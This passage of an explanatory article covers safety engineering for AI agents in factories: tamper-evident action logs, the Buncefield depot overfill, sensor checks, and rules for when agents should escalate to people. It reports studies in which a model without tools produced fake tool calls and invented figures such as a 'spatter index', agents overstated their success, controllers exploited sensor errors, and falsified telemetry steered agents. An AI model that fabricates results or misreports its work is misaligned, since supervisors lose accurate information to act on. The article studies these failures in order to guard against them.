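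The gateway should therefore send each entry to a separate log server that accepts only new entries. The server holds the signing key, preferably in hardware that never releases it. The agent has no account on the server, and the people responsible for production should not administer it.

Shah and Kathrotia describe two systems that already keep hash-chained records of agents' actions. Agent Flight Recorder groups entries into Merkle trees and can publish the roots on a public ledger. In tests on synthetic data, it detected edits, deletions, reordering and split histories. AEGIS holds risky tool calls until a person approves them and records each decision in a signed chain.

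Their own design assumes that no attacker can change the software around the model, and it does not cover an operator who can rewrite the store. Those limits are reasonable for tracing an outside attack, but after an industrial accident the operator is one of the parties under investigation. Only an outside witness can then confirm that the company has not altered its log.

### A standard for logs run by someone else

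A company does not have to run the log itself. The IETF describes transparency services that keep signed statements about supply-chain artifacts, such as software releases or components, in a structure that others can verify. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the SCITT working group published its architecture as RFC 9943 in June 2026. RFC 9943 is a Proposed Standard, which is a firmer status than that of RFC 9162.

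Two companion documents are at earlier stages. The IETF lists the one on programming interfaces as waiting for final editing, and its steering group is due to consider the other, which defines a format for receipts, on 17 December 2026.

In an industrial agent's log, the model version field is the closest fit for this design. A supplier could register a signed statement giving the hash of model release 4.2, and the plant could confirm that the file on its server has the same hash. This would work for a model that runs on site, but if the model runs in the supplier's cloud, the plant has no file to check and must rely on the supplier's claim that it is running release 4.2.

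The architecture is meant for statements about artifacts, not a stream of oven requests. A plant might still use the service as a witness by registering the root of its own log every hour. It would need the service's agreement, since the service decides what it accepts.

### False entries and unlogged actions

The mathematics cannot show that an entry is true. The 27.0 °C reading in the cooling loop, for example, was false. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious client can also insert garbage on purpose. An intruder who controls the gateway controls the content of every later entry.

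Hashes also cannot rule out unlogged actions. If a technician changes the oven's setpoint at its local panel, the change doesn't pass through the gateway, so the log remains valid but is incomplete. Shah and Kathrotia list routes that bypass the log as an open problem in their design, along with attackers who flood the log with events.

A plant can reduce this problem with another idea from the web. Certificate Transparency is meant to have browsers refuse certificates that do not appear in a log, which leaves certificate authorities little choice about logging them. Similarly, the gateway could send a setpoint to the controller only after the log server returns a receipt for the request. If the log server fails, the agent loses its write access and the oven stays at the last approved value. The ordinary controller and the safety instrumented system must not depend on receipts, because a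 logging failure such as a full disk should never prevent a shutdown.

Finding the remaining gaps requires comparing the log with a record kept outside it. Most controllers can report their current setpoint, and the historian stores it. If the historian shows 192 °C at three o'clock and the last logged change was to 189 °C, someone or something changed the oven's setpoint by another route. A program could run this comparison daily for every value the agent is allowed to write.

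### Finding the step that caused a failure

An intact log can still be hard to interpret. Shah and Kathrotia cite Who&When, a 2025 benchmark in which automated methods had to read intact failure logs from groups of cooperating agents and identify the step responsible for each failure. The best of the first three methods was right in 14.2% of cases. Later methods that trace how one event depended on another have done better on the same benchmark.

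This is difficult partly because the cause may come long before the action. Suppose the oven agent reads a supplier's note recommending 195 °C for a certain paint and saves the figure to its memory. Three weeks later, in a new session, it recalls the figure and asks for a higher setpoint. A log of tool calls would contain the request but not the note. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording every transfer of information, including what goes into memory, what a summary leaves out and what the agent later recalls. Each entry lists the hashes of the data that went in and came out, so an investigator can trace the 195 °C figure back to the supplier.

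They tested this on 240 runs, half of them harmless and half with planted faults of six kinds, such as the agent reusing an approval after a rollback. They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with OpenTelemetry, a common format for tracing software.

| Type of log | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Responsible step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
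| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| All transfers | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the links between inputs and outputs cut the share of correctly identified steps from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing the records of approvals and of the model server's state reduced it to 65.0%. Of these fields, the links are the most valuable for a plant to keep.

Shah and Kathrotia inserted the faults themselves, and their records contain the fields needed to find them, while the Who&When methods had to work with existing logs that lack such fields. The 98.3% therefore does not show that the problem behind the 14.2% is nearly solved. Shah and Kathrotia say their design still needs tests with live models in production systems, and none of their runs involved a plant.

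Finding the technical cause also does not settle who is responsible. In the oven case, the log may show that the agent relied on a supplier's note, that the gateway applied its cap correctly and that the supervisor approved the change in four seconds. People must still decide whether the blame lies with the supervisor or with whoever gave the supervisor 200 requests that day.

### Storage, trade secrets and deletion

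Text entries take up little space. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, the average entry was 524 bytes, and action entries averaged 711 bytes. If the oven agent makes a request every ten minutes and each request produces five entries of 711 bytes, a year's log is less than 200 MB. Most types of entry took a few hundredths of a millisecond to write. Even in 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core.

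Screenshots from a thousand steps, however, can fill hundreds of megabytes or more, and an agent that inspects parts by camera would produce similar amounts. A learned controller that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes also produces a lot of data. The log can hold a hash of each image or set of readings while the full data stays in the historian. The plant must then keep the originals unaltered, because a hash can confirm a reading but cannot recreate it. If the historian later replaces old readings with hourly averages, the stored data will no longer match the hashes.

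Hashes also help protect trade secrets, since a witness sees only the root and learns nothing about recipes or output. Inclusion proofs reveal slightly more, because they contain the hash of a neighbouring entry. Suppose an outsider can guess everything in that entry except the setpoint. An oven that accepts half-degree steps from 170 to 200 °C has only 61 possible setpoints, so the outsider can hash all 61 versions and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry prevents this. For sensitive identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which outsiders cannot calculate without the key.

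An inspector may need to read some entries but not others. Schneier and Kelsey encrypt each entry with its own key, which depends partly on the type of entry. The chain covers the encrypted text, so an inspector can verify the whole log but read only the types for which the company has released keys. For example, the factory could let the inspector read temperatures and approvals but not paint formulas.

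Deletion is the hardest requirement to reconcile with an append-only log. The company may have to keep some entries for a legally fixed period and erase others, such as those containing personal data. It is best to keep names out of the log. The log can identify the supervisor by a random number, and a separate table can link that number to the name. Deleting the supervisor's row from the table later leaves the log's hashes intact, although a lawyer has to judge whether the remaining entry still identifies the person.

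Crosby and Wallach call their method for removing whole entries "safe deletion". Each entry carries a flag for "keep" or "may delete", and each hash higher up the tree includes a flag set to "keep" if any entry below it must stay. Suppose only entries 2 and 3 of the eight are marked "keep". The company can delete the other six and store just H₁, H₄ and H₅₋₈ with their flags in their place. An auditor can still calculate the root from what is left, and can confirm from the flags that the company deleted nothing it had to keep.

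The flags become part of the hashes, so nobody can change them afterwards. The company therefore has to decide what kinds of flag it needs before it starts the log, and a fixed rule in the gateway should set the flags. If the agent or the supervisor could mark an approval "may delete", the company could later delete it and still produce a valid proof that the deletion was proper.

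## When the sensor is wrong: the Buncefield fuel depot, 2005

A tamper-evident log preserves false sensor readings as well as true ones, and every limit or alarm that uses a false reading works from a wrong number. At the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London, a false reading let a petrol tank overflow on 11 December 2005. No AI was involved, but the supervisors relied on alarms set at fixed levels, much as an agent relies on a threshold.

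### Two and a half hours of a flat reading

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency, which regulated the site together as the Competent Authority, investigated the accident. According to their 2011 report, *Buncefield*, Tank 912 could hold 6 million litres. A gauge measured the petrol level, which was displayed on a screen in the control room. Three alarms used that reading: one at a level the supervisor chose, one marked "high" and one marked "high-high". A separate switch, set higher still, should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and sounded a final alarm.

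| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:50, Saturday | Petrol starts to flow into Tank 912 from a pipeline |
| About 01:30, Sunday | Staff finish a stock check and find nothing abnormal |
| 03:05 | The gauge sticks while the tank keeps filling at about 550 m³ an hour |
| By 05:37 | Petrol spills from vents in the tank roof |
| 05:38 | A camera shows vapour flowing out of the walled area around the tank |
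| 05:50 to 06:00 | The flow in the pipeline rises to about 890 m³ an hour |
| 06:01 | The vapour explodes |

The stuck reading was believable because it showed a normal level for a tank that is filling. ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, puts the level at two-thirds of the tank's capacity, while counting back from the overflow at the filling rate of 550 m³ an hour gives a little over three-quarters. The reading stayed below all three alarm levels, so no alarm sounded.

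The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *The Buncefield Incident 11 December 2005* (2008) reprints an earlier calculation that the tank was full at about 05:20. The later time fits the other evidence better. The cameras first showed vapour at 05:38. At the recorded flow rates, 24 minutes of overflow comes to about 250,000 litres, roughly the amount the Competent Authority says had escaped by the explosion.

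Tanker drivers and people outside the depot noticed the white cloud before any instrument detected the overflow. They told the staff, and someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started a water pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour.

The fire spread to more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. The explosion killed nobody, perhaps because the neighbouring industrial estate was almost empty early on a Sunday. It injured 43 people, none of them seriously according to the Board. About 2,000 people had to leave the area, and 20 businesses lost their premises. The Construction Index's *Buncefield safety failings identified* (2011) reports an estimated economic cost of £894 million. Five companies had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

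### Three alarms on one gauge, and a switch without a padlock

The three alarms all depended on the same gauge, so if it stuck, they protected the tank no better than a single alarm.

The gauge had stuck 14 times, or about once a week, since 31 August, when the tank came back into use after maintenance. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes they called in the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Nobody found the cause. The supervisors did not enter the failures in the site's electronic defects log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

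Motherwell had also supplied and installed the switch, in July 2004. A technician tested it by raising a lever, which set off the alarm circuit as if the tank were full. The technician then had to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there. If the lever dropped any lower, the switch could no longer respond to a full tank. The lower position was useful only on switches that detect a low level.

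The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made the padlock's purpose clear. Motherwell's staff apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering, and they installed the switch without it. The alarm could therefore work during a test, but the switch could be left disabled afterwards. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from falling.

The gauge and the switch were separate devices, but the same contractor looked after both, and the site's managers did not track the reliability of either. The Competent Authority points out that the gauge was unreliable and the switch was disabled, and that each fault made the site more dependent on the other device. One supervisor had asked for a back-up switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable.

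The supervisors also had little other information. A single screen displayed the gauge readings for all the tanks, and on the night of the accident the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. The supervisors controlled only one of the three pipelines. For the other two, including the one filling Tank 912, they had no independent information on whether petrol was flowing or how fast.

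Buncefield supports the idea that a threshold on a value gives no protection when the value is false, but with two qualifications. First, the direction of the error matters: if the gauge had stuck above the "high" level, the alarm would have sounded for no reason and someone would probably have checked the tank. Second, the switch was also a threshold, and it could have stopped the petrol whatever the gauge showed if its lever had been locked in place. The failure came from setting several thresholds on one unchecked reading.

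A confidence threshold would have had the same weakness. An agent filling the tank could have been 99% confident that there was plenty of room left, because every level reading it received would have supported that wrong conclusion.

### Six checks on a reading

Some sensor validity checks can detect such a fault. The table lists six checks, roughly from weakest to strongest, with invented limits for a fuel tank.

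| Check | A reading fails if | What it misses | Would it have caught the stuck gauge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The level is below the floor or above the roof | Any wrong value inside the tank | No |
| Rate of change | The level jumps a metre in a minute | Slow drift, stuck readings | No |
| Frozen reading | The level stays the same for ten minutes during filling | Drift | Yes, if the system knew that the tank was filling |
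| Age of data | The last measurement is more than a minute old | An old value with a new time attached | Not if the gauge kept sending the old value |
| Second sensor | Two gauges differ by more than 10 cm | Faults that affect both | Yes |
| Physical model | The level does not rise as the inflow predicts | Drift too slow to stand out from meter errors | Yes |

The check for a frozen reading needs data on whether the tank is being filled or emptied, because the level in an idle tank is flat too. Without that data, the check would raise false alarms every night.

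The physical model for a tank is simple. Whatever flows in and does not flow out must raise the level:

Δh = (Q_in − Q_out) × t / A

Here Δh is the change in level, Q_in and Q_out are the flows in and out, t is the time and A is the area of the tank floor. Suppose 600 m³ an hour flows into a tank with a floor of 500 m² and nothing flows out. The level rises 1.2 m an hour, so a stuck gauge is 0.2 m too low after ten minutes. At Buncefield, the reading was about 92 m³ too low ten minutes after the gauge stuck, and about 1,400 m³ too low when the tank overflowed.

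The engineers have to decide how large a gap fails the check. With a tolerance of 0.1 m, the flat gauge fails after five minutes. But flow meters have errors too, and if the meter reads 2% high, the predicted level rises 2.4 cm an hour faster than the true level, so an accurate gauge fails after a little over four hours. The engineers can prevent this by restarting the comparison every hour, but then a gauge that falls behind by 5 cm an hour will pass every time and be half a metre wrong after ten hours. A second gauge would reveal that drift, unless both gauges drifted together.

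The check needs the outflow as well as the inflow, because a flat reading is correct if 600 m³ an hour is also leaving the tank. The flow figures must also come from somewhere other than the level gauge. At Buncefield the supervisors could in theory have worked out the flow from how fast the tank was filling, but that figure would have depended on the gauge and so could not have been used to check it.

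This check was feasible in 2005. According to the Competent Authority, later versions of the depot's gauging system could sound an alarm when the measured level was inconsistent with the filling data. The same arithmetic can detect wrong stock records, using deliveries and withdrawals instead of flows. It also makes deliberate falsification harder, since an attacker who holds the level reading steady must also falsify the flow data to match.

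### Two out of three

When two sensors disagree, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With three, a safety system can act on what at least two of them indicate, which is called two-out-of-three voting. If the sensors give numbers instead of yes or no, the controller can use the middle value. With readings of 9.1, 9.2 and 6.0 m, it would use 9.1 m, and the faulty gauge would have almost no effect.

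Suppose each sensor fails to detect a full tank with probability p = 0.01, independently of the others. The vote fails when two or three sensors fail:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 3 times in 10,000, compared with 100 times for a single sensor. Suppose each sensor also gives a false alarm with probability 0.01. The table compares the arrangements per 10,000 cases.

| Arrangement | Fails to act on a full tank | Acts when the tank is not full |
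|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 100 |
| Either of two | 1 | 199 |
| Both of two | 199 | 1 |
| Two out of three | 3 | 3 |

Shutting down when either of two sensors detects a problem is slightly safer than requiring detection by two out of three, but it causes far more needless shutdowns. The two-out-of-three rule keeps both missed problems and needless shutdowns low.

These figures assume that the sensors fail independently. But three gauges of the same make may have the same design fault, they may share a power supply, or one technician may calibrate all three wrongly. If 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables all three at once, shared faults alone defeat the vote with probability 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 times in 10,000. The total rises from about 3 in 10,000 to about 8. Adding a fourth sensor of the same make would not reduce the shared faults, but using sensors that work on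 different principles and are maintained by different people could.

The calculation also assumes that somebody finds and repairs failed sensors. The gauge and the switch at Buncefield used different mechanisms, so in theory they were unlikely to fail together. But the gauge was sticking about once a week, and the switch, once its lever had dropped, would fail every time until someone noticed.

### When the model has no reading

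A plant can run these checks in ordinary software, but the agent still has to respond sensibly when a reading is missing. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani tested something close to this with AgentAM, their 3D-printing assistant, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They removed all its tools, left its instructions unchanged and gave it each of 145 prompts five times.

None of the 725 runs produced a warning to the user that the model could not reach its tools. In 62.9% of runs, the model wrote an imitation tool call and stopped. In another 17.5%, it also invented the result. One answer included a made-up "spatter index" of 1.41 with a 90% confidence interval. An engineer could not have told from the answer that no calculation had taken place.

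The instructions probably encouraged this by telling the model to use tools for every quantitative answer. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani therefore tried two other sets of instructions on the 505 runs that asked for predictions or settings. With neutral instructions, the model stopped imitating tool calls, but in 90% of runs it still gave figures, a verdict or recommended settings, and it never mentioned that it had no predictive model to consult. When the instructions told it to admit this, it did so in 80% of its answers. In 70%, it still offered estimates after the admission, and in 16% it gave an answer with no warning.

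They also built a guard, a program outside the model that checks each answer before the user sees it. If no tool has returned a usable result in that turn (an error message does not count), the guard blocks any answer that contains an imitation tool call or a value such as a melt depth in micrometres. With the original instructions, the guard blocked all 612 answers that contained imitation calls. It let through all 29 answers from the normal runs in which the agent had good reason not to use a tool.

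The guard did much worse when the model invented things in plainer language. It blocked only 12% of answers under the neutral instructions and 11% under the explicit ones. With extra rules, it caught 62% of the unsupported answers that carried no warning under the neutral instructions. It still caught only 11% under the explicit instructions, where the model mostly gave verdicts in words. A rule against such verdicts would have blocked 17 of the 29 legitimate answers.

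A tool gateway in a plant can check requests more easily than a guard that reads prose. A request to change a setpoint has fixed fields, so the gateway can fetch the current reading itself and reject the request if the reading is missing or too old. The Harbin experiment showed that missing data should never count as a pass.

AgentAM's guard would not have helped at Buncefield. A stuck gauge still returns a number, so the guard would let the answer through. The experiment covers missing tool results, not sensors that drift or stick.

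In the same paper, when a user asked for a laser setting outside the permitted range, one tool returned the corrected value but not the range. The agent made up a range in 8 of 50 runs. After Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani added the range to the tool's output, the agent stated it correctly in all 50. A tool that reads a tank gauge should likewise return more than "9.2 m". It could add when the measurement was taken, how long the value has been unchanged and whether it passed the validity checks, so that the agent has less to guess.

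Someone may also falsify readings. Shah and Kathrotia, citing earlier work, write that manipulated telemetry (measurements streamed from running equipment) can steer agents that manage IT systems. A false number can then have the same effect as an injected instruction, and a filter that looks for suspicious text will not catch it.

Learned controllers can also favor settings that look good only because of a sensor error, since they search for whatever appears to work best. Suppose ten settings use the same amount of energy, but a faulty meter reads low for one of them. The controller will choose that one and keep choosing it. BCOOLER may have exploited its thermometer error in the same way.

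### Hold, fall back, ask or shut down

The right response to a failed check depends on what the process will do if nobody acts.

Holding the last setting works for a process that is already steady and safe. If a thermometer fails mid-batch, the oven from the earlier example can stay at its last approved temperature while the agent loses permission to change it, provided the oven's own controller has another working thermometer. Holding is the worst choice for a tank that is filling, because it leaves the valve open.

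Falling back means handing the process to a simpler controller, which must not depend on the failed sensor. In the invented cooling loop, the main thermometer reads 1.5 °C low. When the gateway returns the setpoint to 24 °C, the ordinary controller uses the same thermometer, so the water settles at 25.5 °C, which is still acceptable for this reactor. A process with less room for error would need to fall back to the second thermometer or to a fixed fan speed.

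Asking a person works when there is time, and at Buncefield there were two and a half hours. Suppose the last trusted reading in the 500 m² tank was 3 m below the point of overflow. At 600 m³ an hour, that also leaves two and a half hours. But the flow can increase, as it did at Buncefield, where nobody told the supervisors. At 900 m³ an hour, the level rises 1.8 m an hour and the tank overflows in an hour and 40 minutes. The engineers should therefore calculate the deadline from the highest possible flow, count from the last reading that passed the checks, and subtract the time the valves take to close.

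The system should shut the inlet if the deadline passes without an answer, or at once if the process could become dangerous before a person can respond. The Competent Authority repeats a lesson from the inquiry into the March 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, that protection should not rely on operators responding to alarms and that overfill protection should be independent of normal monitoring. According to HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on*, British regulators and industry in 2009 set new benchmarks for overfill prevention and automatic shutdown.

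A plant also has to test that its shutdown works. The screens at Buncefield had a red emergency stop button that should have closed the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. With the switch disabled, the only ways to stop the petrol in an emergency were to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point on the neighbouring site.

The agent should not be able to clear a failed check or widen its tolerance. At Buncefield, all control-room staff could change any setting in the gauging system, including the alarm levels, although the Competent Authority found no sign that this contributed to the accident. A person who clears a check should have to record why. Each time the supervisors freed the gauge on Tank 912, the reading came back and the fault seemed fixed. A simple rule could take a sensor out of service after three failures in a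 month, until a technician finds the cause. The Tank 912 gauge would have reached that limit before the accident.

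## When the model is unsure: robots that ask for help

An agent with sound sensor data can still choose the wrong action, so a plant needs a rule for when the agent should ask a person first. Suppose a wrong action costs L, asking costs c, and the model is right with probability p. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. It should therefore ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

If a spoiled batch costs 20,000 euros and a question costs 100 euros in delay and the supervisor's time, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 99.5% sure it is right. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of asking and L is the loss from a mistake, is the only threshold that minimises the expected cost, provided the model's probabilities are accurate. They also prove that the cost rises as the model's estimates get further from the truth,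 whether they are too high or too low.

The rule depends on the model's calibration. If the model's confidence is 99.5% but it is right only 95% of the time, the rule lets it act, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000 euros per action, ten times the cost of asking for help.

The rule also assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the supervisor is wrong in 1% of cases, asking costs 100 + 0.01 × 20,000 = 300 euros, and the threshold drops to 98.5%. Checking a threshold this high takes a lot of evidence, because a plant needs about 600 actions in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%. For an explosion, L is so large that no plant could collect enough cases, which is one reason to leave such risks to the safety instrumented system.

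### Six signals of doubt

Engineers check calibration by sorting past predictions into confidence bands, such as 80 to 90%, and comparing each band's average confidence with how often the model was right. The average gap across bands, weighted by the number of cases in each, is the expected calibration error.

Well-calibrated confidence scores can still be useless for deciding when to ask for help. If a model is right in 95 of 100 cases and its confidence is 95% every time, its calibration is perfect, but the supervisor cannot tell which five cases to check. A second measure, the AUROC, shows how well the scores separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

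An agent's software can estimate confidence in several ways:

| Signal | Where it comes from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | A classifier's score for each category it knows | A new kind of fault, since the scores add up to 100% across the known ones |
| Token probabilities | How likely the language model rated each piece of text it produced | Whether the content is true; longer answers also get lower scores |
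| Stated confidence | The model's reply when asked how sure it is | Habitual overconfidence |
| Agreement between repeated answers | The same model, asked several times | A mistake the model makes every time |
| Disagreement between models | Several models, asked once each | A mistake they all make |
| Distance from training data | How unusual the current inputs are | Errors in familiar conditions, or a stuck gauge showing a normal value |

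Different models often make the same mistake. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models predict whether agents would succeed at 100 difficult programming tasks. Before the agents started, all three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Retraining a model can also change how its confidence signals relate to success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model to give better confidence estimates in three simulated environments. Before training, token probabilities predicted success better than the model's stated confidence did. After training, the AUROC of the token probabilities fell to about 0.40 and 0.43 in two of the environments, below the chance level of 0.5, so high token confidence there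 was slightly associated with failure. A plant that sets a confidence threshold for one version of a model should therefore test it again after every update.

### KnowNo's procedure

A well-known attempt to turn unreliable scores into a dependable rule for asking dates from 2023. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, a paper from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, described a method called KnowNo for robots that take instructions in plain language. Their example is a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works in four steps:

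1. A language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses a letter, and the software reads the probability it gave to each of the five. Comparing single letters avoids the penalty on longer answers.
3. The software discards every option whose probability is below a threshold set in advance.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot.

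The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out for practitioners. It needs calibration examples, which are past cases with known right answers that the model did not see in training. Each example gets a score:

s = 1 − (the model's probability for the right answer)

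A high score means the model gave the right answer a low probability. Suppose there are 99 examples and the target is 90%. The engineers sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th score is 0.70, the software keeps every option that scores 0.70 or less, meaning those with a probability of at least 30%.

If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, both remain and the robot asks for help. If it gives them 80% and 12%, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot acts.

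If a new case comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right option is kept.

This argument holds even if the model is poor. Wrong and right options then get similar scores, so more of them remain and the robot asks for help more often. In KnowNo's tests with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the model favoured the letters D and E regardless of which options they stood for. KnowNo still reached its 85% target, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

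Higher targets need more examples. A 99.5% target needs at least 199. With fewer, the method can guarantee that rate only by keeping every option, which makes the robot ask for help every time.

### The robot experiments

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two physical setups. In the first, a robot arm sorted toy food by a person's tastes, which the instructions only partly described. In the second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen picked up, put away or threw out objects after ambiguous requests. They compared KnowNo with a robot that never asks for help and with a simpler method that takes the most likely options in order until their combined probability passes a fixed level.

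| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo came close to its target both times and asked for help less often than the simpler method. But the robot that sorted food needed help in 92% of trials to get the plan right three times out of four, and a factory would save little work at that rate. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so an agent with clear orders should need to ask less.

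In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of action. It assumes that the robot can carry out the action, that the person answers correctly, and that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, so a false sensor reading would undermine the guarantee.

In simulation, the team also asked the model 20 times, with different examples in the prompt each time, and counted the answers. This sometimes worked well, but it took 20 times as much computing, and in some scenarios the model didn't choose the right option in any of the 20 attempts.

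A later method, *CoFineLLM* (2025), trains the language model so that conformal prediction, applied afterwards in the usual way, leaves fewer wrong options. This substantially reduced how often the robot needed help, including in hardware tests with tasks and surroundings different from those in training.

### What a 90% guarantee leaves open

The guarantee is an average over all cases, including those in which a person helped. Suppose an agent asks for help with 60 of 100 requests and gets them all right, but acts alone on the other 40 and gets 10 wrong. It meets a 90% target, but it is right only 75% of the time when it acts alone. In the kitchen test, the robot acted alone in 33% of trials and had the wrong plan in 13%. If every wrong plan came when it acted alone, it was wrong in about four out of ten of those trials. The cost rule uses the error rate for actions taken alone, so a plant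 has to measure that rate separately.

The average can also hide poor results in one group. If 95 of 100 batches use standard paint and 5 use a delicate one, an agent can meet a 90% target while getting every delicate batch wrong. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of software that checks identity photos, reports that on one criterion overall coverage (the share of cases where the right answer was not ruled out) was on target, but coverage among photos that broke the rule was only about 40%.

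Engineers can fix this by calibrating each group separately, but then each group needs its own examples. If delicate paint makes up 5% of production, the oven would have to run almost 2,000 batches to produce 99 examples of it.

A change in the process breaks the guarantee. If the paint supplier switches to another solvent, a new batch no longer comes from the same source as the 99 examples, and its score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A medical study, *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), measured the effect of a similar change on five models for predicting kidney disease. Four met a 90% coverage target on patients from the original dataset, but coverage for all five fell to between 21 and 25% on patients from another dataset.

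*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) reduces the damage from gradual drift by giving recent examples more weight when setting the threshold. This helps when a heater slowly wears out, but it helps less on the day a new solvent arrives, because there are no examples with it yet.

### A test on five years of production data

Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, tested conformal prediction on five years of real factory records, covering about 1,200 batches of a chemical used in chip-making. Most of the researchers work for the Merck Group. During the five years, a supplier of one raw material moved production to another site, which affected about 30% of the batches.

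One model predicts a batch's quality from its raw materials before production starts. Conformal prediction adds a range to each forecast, which the factory can compare with its control limits. For example, if the upper limit is 60, a forecast of 52 to 58 is safe to use, but if the range is 55 to 61, a person should decide. Europe's draft rules for AI in medicine production include a similar "undecided" outcome.

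Updating the model every five batches worked best of the retraining schedules compared, under both sudden changes and gradual wear. The comparison replayed old records, so it does not show how staff would act on the ranges.

The production rate also limits how fast a factory can recover its guarantee after a change. This plant makes three or four batches a week, so collecting 99 new calibration examples would take 25 to 33 weeks, and the process might change again in that time. Until there are enough examples, it is safer to send more decisions to a person.

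### Confidence over many steps

An agent that diagnoses a fault, looks up a procedure and then changes a setpoint can go wrong at any step. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. The whole task succeeds 99% of the time if the errors always occur together, for instance because one misread document spoils everything after it, but only 90% of the time if they never do. Accurate confidence for each step is therefore not enough to determine the confidence for the task, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows more formally.

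KnowNo handles multi-step tasks by calibrating on whole sequences of actions. Each calibration example is a complete task, scored by the step where the model assigned the lowest probability to the right action. The resulting threshold applies at every step. Each example needs a known right action at every step, and such examples are harder to collect for an open-ended investigation than for sorting food.

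Lin and colleagues also ran four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs hid overconfidence late in the run, when an agent may be about to make its final change.

The agents in the study by Kaddour and colleagues were badly overconfident about finished work:

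| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Confidence usually fell as the work went on, by about the same amount in successful and failed attempts, so watching for a drop would not have helped catch failures here. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs worked better. The share of failed tasks given at least 70% confidence fell from 72% to 45%.

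Past results can correct an agent's overconfidence, but they cannot add information that its confidence signal lacks. When the researchers rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates to match its record, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Rescaling leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so their AUROC stayed at only 0.58. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) reports a similar result with a small statistical model that reads token probabilities from an agent's entire run. On a set of very hard exam questions, the model cut the calibration error from 0.656 for stated confidence to 0.031, but raised the AUROC only from 0.614 to 0.644. After such a correction, the agent's average confidence is close to its actual success rate, but the supervisor still learns little about which request to check.

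### Whether agents stop when they should

A system can let the agent decide when to ask for help instead of using a confidence score to trigger the question, and several 2026 tests measured how well that works. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 tasks, each written in two versions. In one version the agent should act, and in the other a single change makes acting wrong. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models were right in 80.6% of cases where they should act and 59.1% of cases where they should not.

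The models did worst in the conflicting evidence category, passing an average of 28% of pairs. Two thermometers that disagree would be an example, so a fixed sensor check in the gateway is better than relying on the agent to notice. The models were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. When the warning sign appeared during a task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it.

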